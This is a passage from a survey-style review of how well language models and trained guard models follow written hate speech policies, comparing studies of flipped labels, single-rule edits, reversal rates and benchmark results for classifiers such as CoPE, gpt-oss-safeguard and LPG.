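Four of the eight models gave the flipped label more often than the true one. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B resisted the flipped labels more than the base version, as Wei and colleagues' results would suggest. Flipped labels may not fully explain some of the low scores, because Gemma 3 1B was right only 30.2% of the time with no demonstrations. But its accuracy was 37 points lower with flipped labels than with correct ones, so it clearly used the demonstrations.

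Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, also found that models of about one billion parameters can learn consistently flipped labels, in a group of tasks that included hate speech classification. But they count any improvement over a prompt without examples as learning, which is a much easier standard to meet than giving the flipped label most of the time. The number of examples also matters. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to reverse sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

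### Conflicts in hate speech prompts

The ETHOS results show that a few labeled posts can override the ordinary meaning of a hate speech label in some models. The prompts contained no definitions, so the results don't show what happens when a definition contradicts the posts. Mishra and colleagues tested that conflict, but with political texts and open models of at most 70 billion parameters, so newer or larger models may behave differently.

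The choice of model could matter a great deal. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave 13 models a written instruction, such as to answer in a particular language, followed by up to 50 earlier replies that broke it. The average rate at which a model followed the instruction ranged from 1% to 99% across models, and scores on standard capability tests were a poor predictor of that rate. A result for Llama 3.3 70B is therefore weak evidence about another model, even a more capable one.

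A team that revises its definition of hate speech will normally keep the label "hateful" and change which posts it covers, rather than swap two categories. Its old demonstrations will then be right for most posts but wrong near the new boundary. A model could find this conflict between definition and demonstrations easier to resolve, because the definition doesn't contradict the label name, but it could also find the conflict harder to notice, because most of the demonstrations still fit.

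The crossed design can test this directly with the narrow and broad definitions from the four-post example. The researcher writes demonstrations that include insults with no identity target, and labels one copy of them by each definition. The model then labels new insults of the same kind under every combination:

| Definition in the prompt | Demonstration labels follow | Label required by the definition | Label suggested by the demonstrations |
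|---|---|---|---|
| narrow | narrow definition | not hateful | not hateful |
| narrow | broad definition | not hateful | hateful |
| broad | narrow definition | hateful | not hateful |
| broad | broad definition | hateful | hateful |

The posts, the label names and the model's default notion of hate speech are the same in every row, so they can't explain a change in the labels. If the model labels more insults as hateful in the second row than in the first, the demonstrations caused the increase, and if it labels more in the third row than in the first, the definition did. A team that finds an effect from the demonstrations should relabel them whenever it changes the definition, including every example that a retrieval program might pick.

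## Changing one rule of the policy at a time

Teams often revise a hate speech policy by adding a protected group, removing one or writing an exception. They expect the labels to change only on the affected posts. Researchers can test whether a model follows such a change by keeping the post the same, changing one rule so that the correct verdict reverses, and counting how often the model's verdict reverses too.

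A policy revision can change the correct label of many posts. *Case as Judge* (2026), which proposes a way to update moderation without retraining, uses a dataset of 50,000 social media notes in which a policy change alters the correct label of 10,000.

Researchers can run this test without knowing the model's default notion of hate speech. The two versions of the policy require opposite verdicts, so any fixed default notion must conflict with one of them.

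### Four verdicts for one edit

Suppose a policy prohibits attacks on people for their race, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, disability, gender or occupation, and the platform then deletes "occupation". Two of the posts from the four-post example are enough to test the edit. These are the correct verdicts:

| Policy | "Every estate agent in this town is a parasite." | "Catholics are all liars. Never rent a flat to one." |
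|---|---|---|
| with "occupation" | hateful | hateful |
| without "occupation" | not hateful | hateful |

A model that flags every harsh attack on a group, whatever the list contains, gets three of the four verdicts right and is wrong only about estate agents under the shorter list. A model whose default notion leaves out occupations also gets three right, and is wrong only about estate agents under the longer list. A third model might become more lenient about everything when the list gets shorter. It would clear both posts under the shorter list and be wrong only about the Catholics. All three models are 75% accurate but none applies the list, so the researcher should count the edit as followed only if all four verdicts are right.

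This standard is strict, because a model that applies the list but errs at random on 10% of its verdicts will pass only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of such tests. Reporting the results for each cell also helps, because random errors occur in all four, while a model that ignores the edit keeps failing in the same one.

For the posts that the edit affects, the simplest summary is

reversal rate = correct verdicts that reverse after the edit / correct verdicts before the edit

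The denominator excludes posts that the model had already misjudged, because otherwise a model that never outputs "hateful" would seem to follow every deletion perfectly.

#### Writing the edits

Deleting a group from a list is one kind of edit. *SingGuard* (2026) describes others that its developers use to make training data: widening a rule's scope, adding an exemption, changing what intent or evidence a rule requires, and changing which rule takes priority. Meta's rule on quoted slurs is an example of an exemption. A model that handles a shorter list well may still miss an exemption later in the policy, so a result for one kind of edit doesn't carry over to the others.

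*SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark that adds exceptions to an existing policy, has a validation checklist that is useful for writing such tests. An exception must name the rule it overrides, and the text must break that rule, since otherwise the exception changes nothing. The original rules must stay word for word the same. New rules must avoid vague words such as "excessive", so that two annotators would agree on how to apply them.

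#### Edits that should change nothing

A verdict can also reverse when the policy's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives an example in which an AI agent tries to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the site's terms. Claude Haiku judged this unsafe when the policy said "must not" and safe when it said "is prohibited from". In another example, about a borderline deceptive marketing email, GPT-5.4-mini answered "unsafe" under a strict policy and "safe" under a lenient one, as it should have. These single cases don't show how often either result occurs, but the first is reason enough to test a paraphrase of the original policy alongside every edited one.

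A control post, whose correct label stays the same when the rule changes, matters just as much. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a system that judges whether an AI agent's action complies with the policy and, separately, whether it is safe. The researchers cut the time for which an agent may keep certain data from 90 days to 30. For a request to keep data for 90 days, the safety output changed correctly from "safe" to "unsafe", while the compliance output stayed at "compliant". For a request to keep data for 14 days, which both versions allow, the compliance output was correct both times, while the safety output was "unsafe" both times. Neither output was correct in all four cases, but the 90-day request alone would have made the safety output look better.

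### The elephant rule

Halterman and Keith use the four-verdict design to test whether a model follows a codebook. They add a note to one category, "This category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant", and a sentence to the document, "And we also support elephants". The model classifies the document with and without the sentence, using the codebook with and without the note. If the category is "riot" and the document reports one, that label is wrong only when both the note and the sentence are present.

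The ordinary notion of a riot doesn't involve elephants, so a model can't pass by relying on what it learned in training. It has to apply the note, and ignore the elephants when the note is missing.

Halterman and Keith ran this test on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with the reports of violence in Pakistan. They write that both models "perform poorly" and conclude that the models don't follow the specific rules of a codebook. They report the pass rates only in a bar chart, without exact figures.

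Mistakes that have nothing to do with the note also lower the pass rate. A model fails if it mislabels the unaltered report, and both models did this so often that they could have passed on little more than half of the reports even if they had applied the note perfectly. Halterman and Keith therefore plot accuracy on the unaltered reports next to the pass rate, and the gap between the two is better evidence than the pass rate alone. The added sentence is also slightly unfair, since a careful reader could argue that a report which mentions elephants in five words doesn't discuss them.

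Mistral made the same kind of error with a real exclusion. The codebook for party manifestos excludes education from its welfare spending category. When given a sentence in favor of more money for education, the model gave the welfare label, with the education label in brackets as an alternative.

### Removing a protected group

The closest test to the estate agent example comes from the company Contextual AI. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) tested the company's moderation system on a hate speech policy with an editable list of protected groups. The system searches the policy for passages relevant to a post and gives them to a language model based on Llama 3.3, which decides whether the post breaks the policy.

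The researchers took HateCheck's templates and inserted the names of three groups that many policies leave out: Trump voters, homeless people and furries (a subculture of people who identify with animal characters). This gave them 354 hateful posts and 106 harmless ones for each group. The policy first protected all three groups. The researchers then removed one group at a time from the policy, so that it allowed attacks on that group but still prohibited attacks on the other two.

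| Group removed | Attacks on it flagged before removal | Correct verdicts on all posts about it after removal | Reversal rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump voters | 333 of 354 | 447 of 460 | 96% |
| Furries | 349 of 354 | 456 of 460 | 99% |
| Homeless people | 350 of 354 | 453 of 460 | 98% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For Trump voters, the system made 13 errors after the removal. Even if all 13 were attacks that it still flagged, it had stopped flagging at least 320 of the 333 attacks it flagged before.

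The edits also changed some verdicts that they should not have affected. The number of attacks on Trump voters that the system flagged fell from 333 to 301 when homeless people were removed from the list, and to 306 when furries were removed, although the policy still protected Trump voters. Removing furries also reduced the number of harmless posts about Trump voters that the system judged correctly, from 90 of 106 to 80, so the system had not simply become more lenient. Willats and colleagues suspect that definitions or terms in the policy overlap, though some of the difference may be chance. Verdicts on attacks against the other two groups barely changed.

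These reversal rates are far higher than any in Bunovska's thesis, where two small models kept flagging most of the sentences that Bulgarian law permits. The model's size and the search for relevant passages may both have helped. But Willats and colleagues tested their own company's product and chose groups that a model may not firmly treat as protected by default. Without any mention of these groups, Google's Perspective and the guard model Llama Guard 3 missed most of the attacks on them when the researchers counted only the tools' hate speech categories. OpenAI's moderation tool caught most of these attacks.

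A harder test would remove a group that nearly everyone considers protected, such as Muslims or women. HateCheck has hundreds of posts about each, but the experiment removed only the three added groups.

The system also returns an explanation with every verdict, but an explanation that refers to the new rule is not proof that the model applied it. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits how models handle reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. In that audit, explicit definitions in the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. Researchers should therefore count the verdicts and ignore the explanations.

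### Deleting the violated rule from a long policy

Real policies can contain dozens of rules, and the model has to find the ones that apply. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *LPG* on chatbot conversations, each with its own list of up to 91 rules (13.8 on average). For every conversation that broke a rule, they deleted only the rules it broke, so the correct verdict became "safe".

After the deletion, Qwen3-4B, a small general model, correctly switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned in writing before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply rules written by users, correctly switched in 36% of cases.

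The 64% is probably too high. Small models tend to answer "safe" anyway, and with the full list of rules Qwen3-4B had an F1 of only 0.27. Together with its accuracy of 63%, this implies it correctly flagged about 7 of every 100 conversations. Li and colleagues calculate their rate over the unsafe conversations but don't make clear whether it includes those the model had called safe from the start. If it does, many of the "reversals" are verdicts that never changed, and if it doesn't, the 64% is based on rather few conversations.

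A tendency to answer "safe" can't explain DynaGuard's low figure, because it would have raised the figure. Incomplete reference labels might explain part of it. If a conversation also broke a second rule that the annotators missed, "unsafe" was still the right answer after the first rule was deleted.

Li and colleagues conclude that training on policies has eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about them. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it compares DynaGuard, which has 8 billion parameters, with a general model that has 4 billion, rather than with the model DynaGuard was trained from. They also had an interest in the result, because they were introducing their own guard model.

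#### Reordering the rules

Deleting a rule also moves every later rule up the list. To see how much position matters, Li and colleagues put the same rules in different orders, as others had done with codebook entries. They used a different dataset for this, in which a single rule decides each case.

| Model | Cases with a consistent verdict | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, other orders |
|---|---|---|---|
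| Qwen3-4B | 79.6% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 89.1% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 65.7% | 60.7% | 67.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 86.7% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

DynaGuard lost the most accuracy, but its verdicts were more consistent than those of Qwen3-4B without reasoning. GuardReasoner-3B, a guard model that reasons before answering, was the least consistent and became more accurate when the order changed. Li and colleagues also cite the large standard deviations of the consistency figures as a sign that the verdicts are arbitrary. The standard deviations add no information beyond the averages, because a yes-or-no measure with an average of *p* always has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). For Qwen3-4B, this formula gives 40%, which matches the published figure.

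If reordering alone changes the verdict in 10% to 35% of cases, some of the reversals after a deletion probably happen because the prompt changed at all, not because that particular rule was missing. The experiment needed a control in which the researchers deleted a rule that the conversation did not break. The verdict should then stay "unsafe", and the share of verdicts that turned "safe" anyway would show how many reversals to discount.

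### Why every post needs its own required verdict

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, replaced the whole policy instead of one rule. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to choose "remove" or "allow" for 500 posts from the 2017 Twitter dataset, first without any criteria and then with one of two policies. The permissive policy removes only explicit dehumanization based on protected characteristics, while the strict one removes slurs and any derogatory or offensive language, whatever the intent.

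They measure the share of default verdicts that the policy reversed. For the permissive policy they count only default "remove" verdicts, and for the strict policy only default "allow" verdicts.

| Model | Permissive policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 48.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.4% | 58.1% |

Barreto and colleagues attribute the remaining verdicts to the models' earlier training, which they say counteracts the instruction. They add that the models were fairly confident when they kept their default verdicts, assigning them average probabilities of between 63% and 95%.

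However, many of these verdicts should not have changed. The strict policy removes offensive posts, but the measure covers every post the model had allowed, including harmless ones. Llama had allowed 127 posts, and the rates the paper gives for separate groups of posts imply that annotators had labeled 99 of them neither hateful nor offensive. The other 28 were the only clear candidates for removal. Under the strict policy, Llama changed 61 of its verdicts, so at least 33 of the changes were on posts that the policy probably allows.

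A higher score on this measure can mean worse adherence. The permissive policy has the opposite problem, because it still requires removing a post that dehumanizes a protected group, but the measure counts that removal as a failure. High confidence in such a verdict is appropriate. Changing a single rule avoids most of these problems, because it is much easier to work out which posts the edit affects.

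### The same image under different policies

The largest tests of this kind on recent commercial models use images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 265 images with an average of 7.55 policies each, for 2,000 test cases. Almost every image is allowed under some of its policies and prohibited under others. For instance, a picture that contains nudity may be allowed under a policy for medical education but prohibited under one for families.

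Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting. The researchers took the majority answer on each fact, and a program applied each policy's rules to those answers to produce the label. The correct label for an image therefore changes only when the rules change.

Song and colleagues report accuracy, F1 and a policy shift score, which gives credit only when a model correctly handles a change of verdict on the same image. The figures are averages over two halves of the benchmark, one of which uses policies that their own model was not trained on.

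| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy shift score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 0.706 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 0.578 | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 0.398 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 0.610 | 2.4 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B (their own) | 78.1% | 0.769 | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0% | 0.901 | not reported |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never followed a change of policy, so a high F1 doesn't show that a model can adapt to a new policy. If the policy shift score is the share of pairs with both verdicts right, random guessing would score 25, more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Claude's low score suggests it often gave an image the same verdict under both policies.

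People were 89% accurate, which suggests that the labels and images did not cause most of the errors. But a model can also fail by overlooking something in the picture, a problem that has no equivalent in a short post. Each prompt also contained seven policies, covering subjects such as violence, drugs and personal data, and an image was acceptable only if it passed all seven. The results are therefore weak evidence of how these models would handle a one-line change to a hate speech policy. Newer models from the same companies may also do better.

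An earlier benchmark changes the image as well as the policy. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to make a harmless copy of each unsafe picture, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Annotators labeled 62 such pairs under five policies. The most permissive policy allows every image in the set, including hateful and shocking ones. The strictest prohibits 59% of the images, and one of its rules prohibits any image of a kiss.

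These two extremes are the most useful for testing whether a model applies the policy or its own default notion, because few people, and presumably few models, would draw the line there unprompted. Under the permissive extreme, however, a model that always answers "safe" gets a perfect score. Piao and colleagues found that guard models trained on one policy did much worse on policies they had not seen, and that some became worse at following instructions in general.

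### Reasoning before the verdict

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This could help them follow the policy, because they can restate the relevant rule and compare the post with it, and the restatement then influences the verdict along with the prompt.

The gains from reasoning are fairly consistent. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B followed more of the deletions with reasoning, and its verdicts depended less on the order of the rules. On the images, reasoning raised the policy shift score of Qwen3.5-4B from 4.4 to 17.8 and that of the larger Qwen3.5-35B from 18.6 to 29.8. Step-by-step reasoning also helped in the earlier tests by He and colleagues with swapped label names, where it nearly doubled a very low score.

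F1 would have been misleading here too. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B's F1 on the images fell from 0.474 to 0.316, while its accuracy and policy shift score both rose.

Reasoning still left most of the image changes unhandled, and it slowed Qwen3.5-4B from less than a tenth of a second per image to about 20 seconds. A platform that checks millions of posts a day could hardly use reasoning on all of them, but a researcher with a few thousand posts could.

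Li and colleagues argue that free-form reasoning often uses the policy only superficially and relies instead on a general sense of what is unsafe. Their model first identifies the intent behind a message, then picks out the rules that might apply, and finally gives a verdict with the number of the violated rule. Anyone can ask for the rule number in an ordinary prompt. If the model flags the post about estate agents after the platform has deleted "occupation", it has to cite a rule that doesn't cover the post, and a human reviewer can spot the mistake without knowing how the model reached it.

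## Training models to follow the written policy

Some developers now train models to apply whatever policy the prompt contains. Ordinary fine-tuning is poorly suited to this because a model can learn the labels from the posts alone if every training post has one fixed label. In effect, the model adopts its annotators' shared notion of hate speech as its new default. Mishra and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make models more accurate without making them rely more on the definitions.

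Training rewards a model for reading the policy only if the correct label depends on the policy. The post about estate agents would have to appear in the training data at least twice, labeled hateful under a policy that lists occupation as a protected characteristic and not hateful under one that doesn't.

### Contradictory examples

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe a guard model with 9 billion parameters that they trained on such a dataset. They call the method contradictory example training. It covers seven subjects, including hate speech, harassment and drug sales, and works in four steps:

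1. The researchers write a moderately strict policy with a definition, a list of what it prohibits, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples.
2. They derive four more policies from it, ranging from very permissive to very strict, by adding or removing prohibitions and exceptions. Each has its own wording.
3. For some of the subjects, they make three to five small edits to each of the five policies, such as dropping a protected group, and leave the rest of the text alone. This produces 15 to 25 policies per subject.
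4. They label the same posts under every policy, and train the model on all the combinations of policy, post and label.

The third step matters most for hate speech. After the second step alone, a model could do well by flagging more posts whenever a policy sounds strict. That doesn't work when a policy drops a group, because only the labels of posts about that group change.

How hard this training pushes a model to read the policy depends on how many posts are contested. Suppose each post appears under five policies, and 70% of posts have the same label under all five. Half of the others are prohibited under two or three policies, and half under one or four. A model that looks only at the post and gives its most common label is then right on

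0.70 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.91

of the training examples. Reading the policy can gain it only the remaining 9%.

#### Where the labels came from

The method also needs policies so clear that each post has one correct label. If a policy is vague, a model can do well by guessing what most people would find offensive.

To find unclear passages, Chakrabarti and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus paraphrase each draft policy. SafetyKit, a moderation tool based on GPT-4, then labeled posts under both versions. People reviewed the posts whose two labels differed and revised the policy. The team repeated this process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

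The procedure compares one tool's labels under two wordings, which is a weaker guarantee than the agreement among human readers that the researchers describe. A tool that applied its default notion of hate speech regardless of the wording would produce identical labels both times. People reviewed only the posts whose labels differed, so a mistake that SafetyKit made under both wordings would have gone into the training data. The strict and permissive policies did produce different labels, so SafetyKit must have used them to some extent. But CoPE may have learned some of GPT-4's default notion along with the policies.

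#### Does CoPE interpret the policy?

Chakrabarti and colleagues conclude that their method can produce models capable of "true policy interpretation". They tested CoPE on posts and policy variants that they kept out of the training data, and on ETHOS, a public hate speech dataset.

| Model | Policy it applies | F1, internal hate speech set | F1, ETHOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE | the one in the prompt | 91% | 84% |
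| GPT-4o | the one in the prompt | 87% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | the one in the prompt | 73% | 74% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | its own fixed categories | 74% | 83% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | its own fixed categories | 80% | 82% |

A good score on ETHOS is little evidence that a model follows the written policy. Llama Guard 3, which applies a fixed notion of what is unsafe, scored within a point of CoPE, so ETHOS evidently contains few posts that a common notion of hate speech would mislabel. CoPE's score has nonetheless been taken as a sign that it generalizes well to new policies.

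The internal set separates the two kinds of model better. But its labels came from the same process as CoPE's training labels, and the new policies are variants of ones that CoPE had seen. GPT-4o had lower recall than CoPE on this set (78% against 93%) but higher precision. CoPE may partly have learned how strictly SafetyKit applies a policy of this type. The comparison also leaves out Gemma 2 9B, the model CoPE was trained from, so it doesn't show how much the training helped.

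Measuring CoPE's reversal rate on pairs of policies that differ by one protected group would test more directly whether it follows the written policy. The third training step already produces such pairs. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that nobody has yet defined a good measure of how steerable a classifier is.

Chakrabarti and Willner also have a commercial interest in the answer. They work at Zentropi, which offers CoPE as an online service, and the newest version that handles images, *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, requires a commercial license.

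### Later tests of CoPE

In May 2026 the company released a text-only successor, described in Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, and this time it published the scores of the untrained base model. The test used relabeled posts and policies that were not in the training data. These are F1 scores:

| Model | Hate speech | Toxic speech | Average of seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
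| Gemma 4, its base model | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| CoPE, first version | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The training barely improved Gemma 4's performance on hate speech, and GPT-5.4 did better than both the trained and untrained models. On toxic speech, the training raised the score by 0.15. Chakrabarti and colleagues define toxicity unusually narrowly, as incivility towards other people in the same conversation. GPT-5.4 caught every toxic post, but only 41% of the posts it flagged were toxic by this definition, compared with 76% for CoPE-B.

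This roughly fits the idea that the training helps most where a policy departs from the common notion. But CoPE-B had learned from other versions of the toxicity policy, so it could have adopted Zentropi's idea of toxicity as its new default. Testing it with a policy that prohibits all rudeness, including rudeness about people outside the conversation, would help show whether it did.

Zentropi says it will publish a separate benchmark of steerability. ROOST, an organization that promotes open safety tools and distributes CoPE-B, reports that its members regularly complain about the lack of reliable benchmarks for safety models. It adds that models that accept any policy are even harder to evaluate.

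*To Jev or Not?* independently tested several models, including the first version of CoPE, on four hate speech datasets, giving the models each dataset's own definition. Jev is a model that takes written criteria and returns one of a set of allowed answers with probabilities, without generating text. The table shows macro F1.

| Model | HateCheck | Dynamically Generated | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
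|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE | 0.936 | 0.826 | 0.641 | 0.676 |
| Jev | 0.960 | 0.826 | 0.738 | 0.691 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.976 | 0.897 | 0.776 | 0.682 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no special training | 0.782 | 0.674 | 0.688 | 0.719 |

CoPE did far better than the small general model on the first two datasets and worse on the other two. HateCheck's labels should follow its definition closely. HateXplain's documentation gives no exact definition, so the researchers borrowed one from the older Twitter dataset whose categories it uses. A model that applied the borrowed definition faithfully could therefore lose points on HateXplain. The scores fit that explanation, but HateCheck consists of short invented posts, so the scores would also fit a model that is worse at reading real ones. The researchers ran CoPE in a compressed form, which may have reduced its accuracy.

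A model built to accept written criteria may not benefit from them. In this study, adding the dataset's definition changed up to 28% of a model's labels. It significantly improved agreement with the annotators in 29% of the comparisons and significantly reduced it in another 29%.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models with about 120 and 20 billion parameters. They are trained to reason in writing from the policy in the prompt before they give a label. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which each prompt contains several policies, and a model gets credit for a text only if it labels the text correctly under all of them.

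| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal model) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the base model | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, the base model | 32.1% |

An accuracy of 46.3% is better than it sounds, because the standard is very strict. If a model is right on each policy with probability *a*, and its mistakes on *n* policies are independent, it gets all of them right with probability *a*ⁿ. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. If there were ten, 46.3% would correspond to an accuracy of 92.6% on each, because 0.926¹⁰ ≈ 0.46, and the base model's 32.5% would correspond to 89.4%. Training would have reduced the error rate per policy from 10.6% to 7.4%, which is a useful but fairly modest gain.

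On two public moderation datasets, the larger model's F1 was 2.5 and 2.6 points higher than its base model's. As with ETHOS, most of those labels may already match a common notion of what is harmful.

OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially for complex risks. It also says the model's reasoning takes so much time and computing power that it would be difficult to run on everything a platform publishes. OpenAI itself uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content the Safety Reasoner examines.

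#### Policies with exceptions

*SafePyramid* tests gpt-oss-safeguard on 1,000 chatbot conversations, each with three versions of a policy. The first version contains plain rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrites everything in terms of invented concepts that the policy defines. A model has to name exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, usually five or six.

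The researchers ran the test in two ways. In the first, the model reads the whole policy. In the second, it judges one rule at a time, using the relevant parts of the policy, which the researchers gathered beforehand. The table gives the percentage of conversations with exactly the right set.

| Model and method | Plain rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
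| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

When the policy contained exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard's score rose from 2.0% to 42.3% if it had to judge only one rule at a time. It could evidently apply most of the rules, but it couldn't find the relevant ones in a list of about 29 and work out how they affect each other. A hate speech policy with many exceptions, like Meta's, could cause the same problem.

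Like the elephant rule, the invented terms make a model's default notion useless. Both models did very badly on them, even with one rule at a time. Some of this must be due to the strange vocabulary, which an ordinary policy wouldn't have, so the 8.0% overstates how much gpt-oss-safeguard depends on familiar ideas.

Other guard models did worse. DynaGuard-8B found the right set for 6.5% of the conversations with plain rules and for almost none of the others, even when tested one rule at a time. It had switched correctly in only 36% of the earlier rule-deletion tests.

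### Citing the violated rule

Li and colleagues, who ran those deletion tests, trained their own guard model, LPG, to name the rule that a message breaks. The 40,000 training examples come from several safety datasets. The researchers tried never to show the model the same list of rules twice, so that it could not learn that, say, the third rule is usually the one broken.

Writing out the reasoning for each message would be slow, so LPG computes ten internal vectors, one after another, in place of words. A larger model wrote explanations of the sender's intent and the relevant rules, and LPG learned to compress these two stages into the vectors. It outputs only the verdict and the rule numbers as text.

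Li and colleagues tested LPG on two datasets. The first is GuardSet-X, where a single rule decides each case. The second is a harder version of DynaBench, in which they shuffled the rules and added copies of conversations with the violated rule removed.

| Model | Accuracy, GuardSet-X | Accuracy, altered DynaBench | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPG-4B | 96.9% | 72.2% | 0.7 s |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 71.8% | 1.3 s |
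| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 77.3% | 65.0% | 8.4 s |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 63.1% | 0.2 s |

LPG's clearest advantage is speed. Its large lead on GuardSet-X is less impressive because it trained on other examples from that dataset. The altered DynaBench is a better test of whether a model uses the rules it is given, and LPG beat DynaGuard-8B by only 0.4 points there. On a third dataset, which neither LPG nor DynaGuard had trained on, LPG had an F1 of 77.9%, compared with 77.0% for a smaller DynaGuard model and 87.8% for GPT-4o.

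*AdaGuard* (2026) describes another guard model that identifies which rules were violated, in this case by the actions of AI agents. The rule labels can change from one policy to the next, so the current prompt alone determines what "rule 4" means. The 4-billion-parameter model was right on 71.8% of DynaBench, but that figure isn't comparable with the results on Li and colleagues' altered version of the benchmark.

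Citing a rule doesn't prove that the rule led to the verdict, and neither does writing an explanation. Majumdar and colleagues compared the rules that two models cited for posts on Bluesky and found that the models used only a small part of the policy. The models cited different rules when their verdicts differed. For one post, gemma4 focused on hostility to Christians and called it intolerance, while qwen3.5 focused on the crude language and called it rude. In such disagreements, gemma4's citations supported its verdict better only 51% of the time. Both models could find a plausible rule for whatever they had decided, which is easy in a long policy. Deleting the cited rule and checking whether the verdict changes would be a stronger test.

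### Storing the policy as past cases

A platform can also avoid having a model read the policy. *Case as Judge* proposes CaseLaw, a system in which the policy exists only as a library of past posts with their current labels. The researchers, who work at Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote, tested the system on hostility between men and women.

A language model first summarizes a new post in a fixed format that includes the post's main claim and its most suspicious phrases, quoted word for word. The system turns this summary into a vector and finds the 16 most similar cases. Each case has its own similarity threshold, and a case that meets its threshold counts as one vote for its label. The post gets the label with the most votes, or goes to a human moderator if no case meets its threshold. When the policy changes, the staff relabel the affected cases without changing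 the models.

The researchers compared this with other methods before and after a policy change that gave 20% of the posts a new label. The table shows recall averaged over the four labels, which range from safe to high risk.

| Method | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG (fine-tuned model with retrieved examples) | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 65.6% |
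| Policy in the prompt, no examples | 49.8% | 46.1% |

The fine-tuned model scored close to what it would have by repeating its old answers. About 80% of its previously correct labels, or 61% of all posts, would still be correct, and a few of its old mistakes would now be correct by chance. It therefore seems to have adapted very little, either because it ignored the revised policy or because it never received it. Class-RAG's score fell even more. If the researchers updated its examples along with CaseLaw's, the labels it learned in training must have influenced it more than the new ones in the prompt.

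The comparison favors CaseLaw because its library had the new labels for all the affected cases, around 8,000 of 40,000. The study shows that relabeling cases avoids retraining, but it doesn't show how CaseLaw would compare with a fine-tuned model trained on the same new labels.

CaseLaw's votes resemble the nearest-neighbor vote that Mishra and colleagues used as a baseline, which also did well without any definition. No model has to interpret the new policy, so a model's default notion of hate speech has little chance to override it. That notion can still affect which phrases the first model quotes as suspicious. People also have to apply the new policy to every affected case, and if they rely on their own idea of hostility, the system will copy their decisions.

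Adding past cases to the written rules can also help. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) gave Jev and a similar model, Laya, the full set of rules, then added the five most similar past decisions. They used several datasets, one of which sorts sentences by 41 categories of Facebook's hate speech policy. The past decisions generally helped Jev pick the exact rule. For Laya, the past decisions often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling violations from acceptable posts.

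### Cost, speed and clear policies

The methods put the work in different places:

| Method | What a policy change requires | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | new labels and retraining | fast |
| CoPE | editing the policy | under 0.2 s per post |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | editing the policy | slow, because it reasons in writing |
| LPG | editing the list of rules | about 0.7 s per case |
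| CaseLaw | relabeling the affected cases | one model call and a search |

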